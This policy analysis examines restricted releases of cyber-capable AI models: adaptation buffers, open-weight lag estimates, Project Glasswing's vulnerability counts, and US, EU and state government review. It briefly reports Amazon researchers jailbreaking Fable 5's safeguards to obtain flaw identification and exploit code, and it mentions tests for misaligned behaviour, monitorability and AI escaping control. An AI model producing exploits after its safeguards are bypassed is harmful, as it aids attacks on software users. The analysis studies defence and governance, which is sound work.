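Whether to wait depends on how much the developer expects to learn. Suppose that publishing the weights is worth $20 million a month to users beyond what hosted access gives them, so a three-month delay costs them $60 million. Suppose also that the model has a 5% chance of being seriously dangerous, and that publishing a dangerous model would cause $2 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. With these invented figures, the delay is worthwhile only if the hosted period would have at least a 60% chance of revealing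 the danger. Merely waiting and watching for complaints would probably not reach 60%. Thorough tests might, and they might also take less than three months.

The calculation assumes that the developer would act on what it found. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 17 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot left 11 days between introducing the model and the latest planned date for publishing its weights. A developer will find it harder to stop a release once it has announced a date and customers are waiting. It could instead announce the tests the model must pass and set the date afterwards.

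## Setting the length of the restricted period and using it

A developer that restricts a dangerous model gives other people time to prepare, but only partly controls how much. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time the adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It begins when a capability first appears, or when someone can clearly forecast it, and ends when the capability is widely available. To choose the length of a restricted period, a developer has to estimate when the buffer will end and what defenders can finish before then.

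### Why the time runs out

Training the best available model costs more every year, but the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls sharply soon after someone first reaches it. Toner argues that the falling cost is the one that matters for misuse, because a model that can help a novice hack a power grid remains dangerous after better models appear. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone who owned a plot of land. Toner therefore prefers to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities for a limited time and use the delay to strengthen defences.

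Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that reaching a given level of performance costs less each year because chips deliver more computation per dollar and better training methods need less computation. This has an access effect, because more developers can afford that performance, and a performance effect, because every developer gets a better model for the same money. If a model costs $100 million to train and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year, a competitor can match it after two years for about $11 million, while the original developer can spend another $100 million on a much better model. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first and can warn everyone else about it.

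Once one developer publishes the weights of a capable model, attackers can run it without paying to train their own, so the least cautious developer can end the buffer for everyone.

Toner says developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Earlier forecasts lengthen it without making anyone wait for a product. For example, OpenAI wrote of its Deep Research system that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as a sign that the buffer for that capability had already begun. For Claude Mythos Preview, six weeks of the buffer had passed when Anthropic announced the restricted release on 7 April 2026, because its staff had begun using the model widely on 24 February.

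Toner does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. Attackers could still do enormous damage if several dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years, or if defences prove very hard to change. The argument covers only misuse by people, and Toner is less hopeful that society could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Researchers usually estimate the buffer from the lag between closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and open-weight models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a simple calculation: the release date of an open-weight model minus the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as well. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on an index of difficult tests, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model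 in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag measures how long ago closed models reached the open model's level, and open models may take a different amount of time to reach the level of today's best closed model.

The estimate also depends on which tests are used. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. In October, its *Open-weight models* added an estimate from a separate cyber index, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cyber skills through specific tasks and simulated networks. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public data from those with private data.

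| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Developers can tune a model for tests they have seen, which may explain why open models look further behind on private benchmarks. The estimates also differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that the lag in cyber performance had shrunk from between six and ten months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag in general performance had widened slightly since October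 2025.

If the lag behind Mythos Preview fell within AISI's range, open-weight models would match its cyber skills between early August and early November 2026. With a lag of ten months, they would do so in February 2027. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. A developer should plan for the early end of such ranges, because defenders lose much less by being ready too early than too late.

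Competitors' hosted models can arrive even sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview. AISI says both models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had observed. GPT-5.5 refused many dangerous requests, so its release did not end the buffer, but from then on the buffer depended partly on OpenAI's safeguards.

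### What each extra month achieves

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), sorts measures into those that avoid harmful uses of AI, those that defend against them, and those that remedy the damage. For cyberattacks, prosecuting criminals can deter some attempts, repairing software can make others fail, and backups can limit the losses from attacks that succeed. The paper describes adaptation as a cycle in which society assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and reassesses. It defines resilience as the capacity to adapt in this way.

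Much of this work can be done without access to the restricted model. Toner's examples include training critical infrastructure operators and planning how an economy would recover from a major cyberattack. For biological threats, Toner suggests screening DNA orders, improving disease monitoring and stockpiling protective equipment. Some of these measures take years, so a few months of restricted release is only enough time to start them.

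Software repairs are easier to count. Suppose defenders know of 1,000 flaws when the restricted period begins and fix 20% of the remaining ones each month.

| Month | Fixed during the month | Remaining at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 800 |
| 2 | 160 | 640 |
| 3 | 128 | 512 |
| 4 | 102 | 410 |
| 5 | 82 | 328 |
| 6 | 66 | 262 |

Each additional month of restricted release prevents fewer losses than the one before. Suppose each flaw fixed before general release prevents an average of $60,000 in losses, and each month of delay costs other users $4 million in benefits. A fifth month is then worthwhile because it prevents about $4.9 million in losses, but a sixth is not because it prevents only $3.9 million. If defenders fix the worst flaws first, the value of waiting falls even faster.

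Now suppose a rival offers the same capability without safeguards at the end of month three, when 512 flaws remain. Waiting no longer keeps the capability from attackers, but it still keeps it from defenders who have not yet been admitted. If wider access for defenders raised the monthly repair rate from 20% to 35%, only 141 flaws would remain after six months instead of 262. The case for widening access would be weaker if the rival vetted its users or had strong safeguards. The developer needs a plan for either case before the restricted period starts, including whom it will admit next and how it will warn everyone else.

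The table leaves out the time users take to install repairs. If that takes a month, attackers can still exploit 512 flaws on some users' computers after four months, even though only 410 remain for developers to fix. Attackers can also study a published repair to find the flaw it fixes. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

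Defenders also keep finding flaws. If they confirmed 200 new ones each month in this example, the list would stay at 1,000. The software would still become safer, because each repair removes a flaw an attacker might have found. But a developer that waited for the list to empty would never release the model.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-documented attempt to use a restricted period in this way. It gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview in April. In June it began admitting about 150 more organisations, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

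The partners found many flaws quickly. Anthropic reported on 22 May that together they had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, the top two grades on a four-grade scale, and that most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model.

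The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a much larger figure from October. Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that the project uncovered between April and July. The company surveyed only some of the partners and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders cannot check these totals, and the count does not show how many of the flaws the partners repaired.

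Anthropic's own search of open-source software is easier to track. By 22 May its models had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to the volunteers and organisations that maintain the software, who had patched 75.

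Anthropic said that such a flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

The next table compares flaws of all grades in May and November. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that quoted the dashboard at the time. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard itself.

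| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these five months, the number of reports grew by about 650 a month and the number of patches by about 100. Maintainers repaired roughly 3% of the average backlog of reported flaws each month. At 3% a month instead of 20%, 833 of the 1,000 flaws in the invented example would remain after six months.

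The true repair rate was probably higher, because Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement. It also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside firm's check, so some describe problems that don't exist and need no patch. The totals are still changing. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic lowered several in November after finding duplicate reports.

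Even so, Anthropic agrees that people cannot check and repair flaws as fast as its models find them, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The usual rules for disclosing flaws also take up much of the buffer, because whoever finds a flaw normally gives maintainers 90 days before publishing the details, which is about half of a six-month lag.

Companies that repair their own code can fix flaws faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general release. A developer can therefore get more flaws fixed during a short restricted period by favouring partners who control the code they scan. For open-source software, it can pay people to check reports and write patches, and hold back minor findings until maintainers have time for them.

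A much smaller project suggests that careful reports help get flaws fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, describes the site's own AI-assisted search of 15 open-source projects. Its staff checked each flaw and prepared evidence before contacting the maintainers, who have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws reported. The site is assessing its own work, and its easier cases may not be comparable to Anthropic's, but the difference in repair rates is large.

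Anthropic also said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them and getting the patches to users. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), business customers have been able to get scan results from Mythos 5 since August without using the model directly. This helps more defenders while the restrictions last, though it also gives them more flaws to fix.

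### Disputes over the results

The most persistent outside critic is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 entries in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws. That is about 0.5% of the entries published in 2026. VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442.

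VulnCheck also reports that Anthropic had recorded 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. KIberblick compared this with Anthropic's data and found that 217 counts only the entries marked "fixed" in the public ledger, a detailed list that accompanies the dashboard. The dashboard's figure of 629 also includes patches by maintainers who never replied to a report. By that wider count, patches rose from 421 at Garrity's September check to 629 in November, so repairs had not come close to stopping. Both counts are still small compared with the number of reports.

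Garrity's criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at flaws graded by both Claude and the software's maintainers. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but the maintainers gave those grades to only 51.3%. Maintainers usually know better whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. Inflated grades waste part of the buffer because maintainers may work on a minor flaw before a dangerous one.

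In November, Anthropic reported that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, but outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. The figure also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner. They found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. One project's results do not establish the error rate for others, but curl's maintainers had to spend time on each report.

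#### Was Mythos Preview unusually capable?

The case for restricting Mythos Preview also depended on how much more capable it was than other models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the common belief that it is better than other models at finding flaws. If cheaper models could find the same flaws, attackers already had much of the capability, and the restriction gave defenders less time than Anthropic suggested. Schneier also objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust it without releasing the details.

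Outside tests support Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview's ability to carry out attacks more than its claims about the model's ability to discover vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports AISI's finding that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. The security company XBOW called the model a significant step up over all existing models on XBOW's test of web exploits. The model also performed best on two academic tests of exploit writing, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, although Anthropic had supported their development.

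Anthropic acknowledged in May that many models on general release could already find large numbers of flaws, but claimed that Mythos Preview had an advantage on the most sophisticated ones. Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, but it may also have searched harder the second time. A fair comparison would give each model the same complete program, the same budget and no hint about where to look, and would count false alarms as well as real flaws. A cheap model that recognises a flaw in a short piece of code has done something much easier than finding one in a complete program.

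Both sides could be partly right. Perhaps defenders could have started using existing models to find many of the flaws before April, and Mythos Preview made it easier to turn a flaw into an attack. In that case the restriction was still useful, but a public warning and help using older models could have reached far more defenders than the partner programme did.

### General release after nine weeks

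Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, on general release on 9 June 2026, nine weeks after it announced Glasswing. That interval was shorter than the 90 days maintainers normally get to repair a flaw. By 22 May, maintainers had patched about one in seven of the high- and critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

The release depended on safeguards, not the number of repairs. In May, Anthropic said it would make models of this class generally available once it had developed far stronger safeguards. On 2 June it wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built them. It released Fable 5 a week later. The safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June, but a hospital or software maintainer could not have planned around the release date.

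The cyber restrictions continued after June. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) stated that the company's generally available models still blocked most cyber work. The Hacker News reports that when Claude Opus 5.5 was tested on 50 cyber tasks, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for users without special access.

A developer can therefore set a different restricted period for each capability. The buffer for attack skills then depends on how long the safeguards hold and what competitors release. For this reason, the developer should keep funding repairs after general release and tell defenders promptly if the safeguards fail.

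### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not as new in kind. It said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

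The timing fits AISI's estimate of the lag, since September was five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. But attackers who use familiar methods may not need a model as capable as Mythos Preview, so the rise does not show that the buffer for its most advanced skills had ended.

It is also weak evidence that Glasswing failed. The project mainly looked for unknown flaws in important software, while many ordinary attacks succeed because of stolen passwords or uninstalled updates. There might have been more attacks without the project, but this is hard to test because no comparable group of countries or companies went without its patches. VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws is also ambiguous. Maintainers may have repaired the others in time, or attackers may never have wanted them.

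The attacks are better evidence about the organisations outside the programme. If good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks, many victims needed help with updates, login security and backups more than they needed a frontier model. In May, Anthropic had advised all network defenders to install patches faster, require more than a password to log in and keep detailed logs, but it had not directly helped most of them do so. A company cannot reorganise the security of every hospital and town council. Governments and the suppliers of common software are better placed to do that, but they need to start while the model is still restricted.

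For each serious attack, investigators could record whether it used a software flaw, when a patch became available and when the victim installed it. If many attacks used flaws that had no patch yet, that would suggest that the restricted period was too short or that patches were developed too slowly. If most victims had not installed an available patch, a longer restricted period would not have helped them unless someone had also helped them install it.

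## Government review before release

A developer can lose control of even a carefully planned restricted release if a government intervenes. No US federal statute requires developers to get approval before releasing an AI model, and President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaims any such requirement. Within four weeks of the order, however, the federal government forced Anthropic to switch off two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch to customers that officials approved. Anyone planning a release therefore needs to know both what governments can require and what they are likely to request.

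### Voluntary testing

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both test models before release. They test what developers choose to give them. Neither is a regulator, so they cannot demand access to a model, order changes to it or forbid its release.

In the United States, early access began with agreements between the government and individual companies. According to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, access to major new models before and after public release. The agreements did not cover some frontier developers or provide for public transparency about the tests.

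The tests cover safeguards and model behaviour as well as dangerous abilities. CAISI examined what GPT-5.6 could do and the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. AISI has run simulated attacks on company networks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists two other AISI evaluations, one for misaligned behaviour and one for monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect such behaviour.

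A government tester can compare unreleased models from rival companies, which the companies cannot do themselves. The tester may also know from intelligence work what attackers are trying to achieve. The developer gets a second opinion from people with no stake in its sales.

Developers can stop cooperating at any time, so a tester that gets access to one model cannot count on getting the next. Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (25 September 2026) that AISI might not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI had evaluated OpenAI's Astra only weeks earlier.

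### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order set up a voluntary review for models with strong hacking abilities. According to The Next Web, an earlier draft would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

The final text, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with four steps:

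1. The government develops classified tests of cyber ability and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems, makes the determination after consulting other officials.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold.
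3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to select the trusted partners, whose early access should help to protect critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners. A developer that wants its partners to start on 1 October could give the government access from 1 September, and the order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and the public's. Many accounts describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises the window as 30 days "before deployment", though its detailed section gives the correct rule.

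The order also does not specify what happens if officials conclude that a model is too dangerous. They can ask the developer to wait, but the section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

This disclaimer is narrow. The order leaves intact the powers that agencies have under other laws, and it gives developers no rights that they could enforce in court to challenge a restriction. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers against Anthropic.

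The review covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might never qualify for it. The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers could also decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks.

Developers still have practical reasons to take part. Morrison Foerster cites the chance to influence who becomes a trusted partner and to build credibility with national security agencies. But the Congressional Research Service notes that a company may face probing questions about its model's design and training data. The government would then hold sensitive details about several companies' models, which would make its systems an attractive target for spies.

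The order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, checks reported flaws and prioritises repairs. This could help with the backlog that Project Glasswing created for software maintainers. But the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the following year's budget, so it was unclear who would pay the people doing the checking.

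### The interventions of June and July 2026

The government intervened in two releases before it had finished the process in the order.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general release; Mythos 5 goes to selected partners | |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals; Anthropic switches off both models | |
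| 25 June | | News reports reveal a White House request to limit the launch |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again | OpenAI opens a preview to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws its controls | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | |
| 9 July | | General release |

#### The directive to Anthropic

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter the company received at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The letter barred access to Fable 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It gave no specific details of the security concern.

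Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply with the government's order only by cutting off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. A developer that wants to avoid this could record nationality when it verifies users in its trusted access programmes. Checking the general public's nationality would be slow and intrusive, and a developer might reasonably decide that the risk of another such order does not justify it.

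Anthropic later learned that the government's concern came from a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify the flaws. Every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration.

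If these results are right, the technique added almost no risk, and the directive was a very large response to a minor problem. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion. The government has published neither the directive nor its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew something Anthropic did not.

The episode also shows that voluntary testing gives a developer little protection. Anthropic lost Fable 5 three days after releasing it, even though it says it had worked with the US government, AISI and others in the weeks before launch to look for weaknesses in the model's safeguards.

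#### The legal basis

The directive probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Act lets the Commerce Department control exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. The department can privately "inform" a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. It has regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China.

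Those letters usually concern particular customers, but the letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign national in the world, a scope that Just Security calls unprecedented. It is also unclear how a power connected with weapons of mass destruction would cover a reported method for finding software flaws.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's later announcement supports the export-control explanation. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models. This included "deemed" exports, which occur when someone gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The government had therefore formally imposed a licensing requirement on exports, but its practical effect was to recall a commercial product.

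#### How the models came back

Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, first. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore it to a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in a letter that didn't change the restrictions on Fable 5. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a Semafor report that the group included more than 100 US institutions.

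This order makes sense if officials trusted known users more than they trusted filters. It also made Anthropic's partners abroad wait, although they might have been repairing software that Americans use.

Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the reported technique. It reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On the day Commerce withdrew its controls, Anthropic also promised to:

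- give government testers earlier access to important models and their safeguards, with its own technical staff to help
- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- provide computing power for government tests and research

Outsiders cannot tell whether officials made any of these promises a condition of lifting the controls.

The dispute had arisen partly because nobody had agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn the result into a real attack, and how easily other people can find the technique. By Anthropic's tests, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. A shared scale would be more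 useful if CAISI or AISI also scored the jailbreaks, because a developer has good reason to rate jailbreaks of its own models as minor.

#### The GPT-5.6 preview

Before the launch of GPT-5.6, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. Axios' source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

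OpenAI had shown the model to the government for about a month and expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI used milder language in its announcement, saying that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders.

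CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told CNBC that the company had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks. The general release came 13 days after the preview began.

Axios' source said the administration had given OpenAI a green light. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official's reply: "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

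The official may well have been right about the law, since nobody has identified a rule that would have stopped OpenAI from refusing. But OpenAI had to decide two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's models, so treating the request as optional would have been a considerable risk.

### The unpublished framework and the autumn releases

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework required by the order. It did not release the document, the test metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

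It remained so on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question may bear on the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were withholding models from AISI. If the framework restricts such sharing, the US review would have displaced a second independent test. The companies may also have had their own reasons for withholding the models.

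OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in stages on 3 September. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme would get it first and paying customers within days. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the early access was meant to let businesses fix vulnerabilities. This staged release resembles the sequence in the executive order, but Axios attributes the earlier delay to OpenAI's own findings about Astra's cyber abilities.

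Later that month OpenAI pulled the planned release of GPT-6.1. In *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, Hale (2026) linked the decision to security concerns, not to a government request.

These releases went ahead, or stopped, without a public dispute like those in June. That could mean the framework was working, that companies had learned to settle problems in private, or that officials had played little part. As long as the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check a release against it, and this includes the release of stronger models by Anthropic and OpenAI in November.

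A customer, such as a hospital that relies on early access to a security model, also cannot tell how long a review might take or whether officials could remove it from the partner list. Morrison Foerster advises businesses to check whether their contracts with AI suppliers cover government access and any resulting delays. Keeping an older model ready would also be sensible, since the June directive affected only Anthropic's two newest models.

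### Duties under European and state law

Three sets of rules outside the federal process require developers to disclose information about powerful models. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can voluntarily follow its Code of Practice to show that they comply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws aimed at the largest frontier developers.

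| | EU Code of Practice, under the AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | Developers choose whether to sign the code, but the Act binds them either way | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| **Before release** | Send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's serious risks and safeguards | Publish a report on the model; the largest developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | Publish a similar report |
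| **After a serious incident** | Tell the AI Office, within a deadline that depends on the harm | Tell the state within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Tell the state within 72 hours |
| **Can officials stop a release?** | They do not approve models in advance, but the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one | No | No |
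| **Largest fine** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under all three, a developer can release a model without waiting for anyone to approve its report. The three differ mainly in who sees the evidence. The EU report goes to officials, who can read confidential details and ask questions. California's report is public, and a developer will leave out more because competitors and attackers can read it.

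The European Commission has been able to enforce its powers over these models since August 2026. A recall under the AI Act could have much the same effect on users as the Commerce Department's directive, but the Act is a published statute that sets out the grounds for a recall, and a developer can challenge the decision in court.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger rule, which would have barred a developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature dropped it when they brought the law closer to California's. Both states' laws now mainly require developers to be open. This gives developers a reason to assess a model before release, because a false statement in the report can lead to a fine, but they still decide whether to release it.

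The state laws identify frontier models by the amount of computation used in training. This is easy to check and lets developers know in advance whether the law covers them. But the threshold indicates ability less reliably as training methods improve. The classified tests in the executive order measure ability directly but leave developers unsure where the threshold lies.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, predicts that the way California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. A developer will rarely want to write a separate safety report for each place where it does business, so the strictest rules can shape what it does everywhere.

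### Should governments have a say?

One reason to involve governments is that they have information companies lack. An intelligence agency may know that a hostile state has been trying to attack a particular kind of power-grid equipment, and that a new model would give that state the skill it is missing. The company could not discover this from its own tests, and the agency could not publish it.

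Another reason for government review is that the people who bear the risk of a release have no vote in the company that decides on it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all leave the final judgement to their own staff and governance bodies. An elected government has a better claim to decide how much risk the public should accept. In its statement on the June directive, even Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It thought the directive met none of these conditions.

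The secrecy of the current process weakens both arguments. Officials need to keep some tests classified, because publishing them might reveal what the government knows about attacks and let developers train their models to stay just below the threshold. But those risks don't explain why the public cannot know who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can appeal. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests secret while publishing a simpler limit, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether to expect a review.

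Secrecy also leaves room for favouritism. Just Security reports speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, Conner imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or delaying a company while clearing a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Conner does not show that either has happened.

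The restrictions on GPT-5.6 are evidence that the government had motives other than punishing Anthropic. OpenAI had to accept them two weeks later, apparently because its model had similar abilities. Still, OpenAI could negotiate before its launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using. That difference might reflect hostility, or only that Anthropic launched first and the Amazon report appeared after that launch. If the government published its reasons, it would be possible to tell which explanation is right.

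Delay creates a particular problem when the danger is cyberattack, because under the executive order trusted partners get access only after the government's review. AISI estimates that open-weight models reach the cyber skills of closed ones after four to seven months. If competitors kept to their own schedule, a full 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that time before any outside defender had the model. The 90 days in the May draft would have used up between 43% and 75%. Officials could avoid most of this loss by giving a few defenders access while the tests continue.

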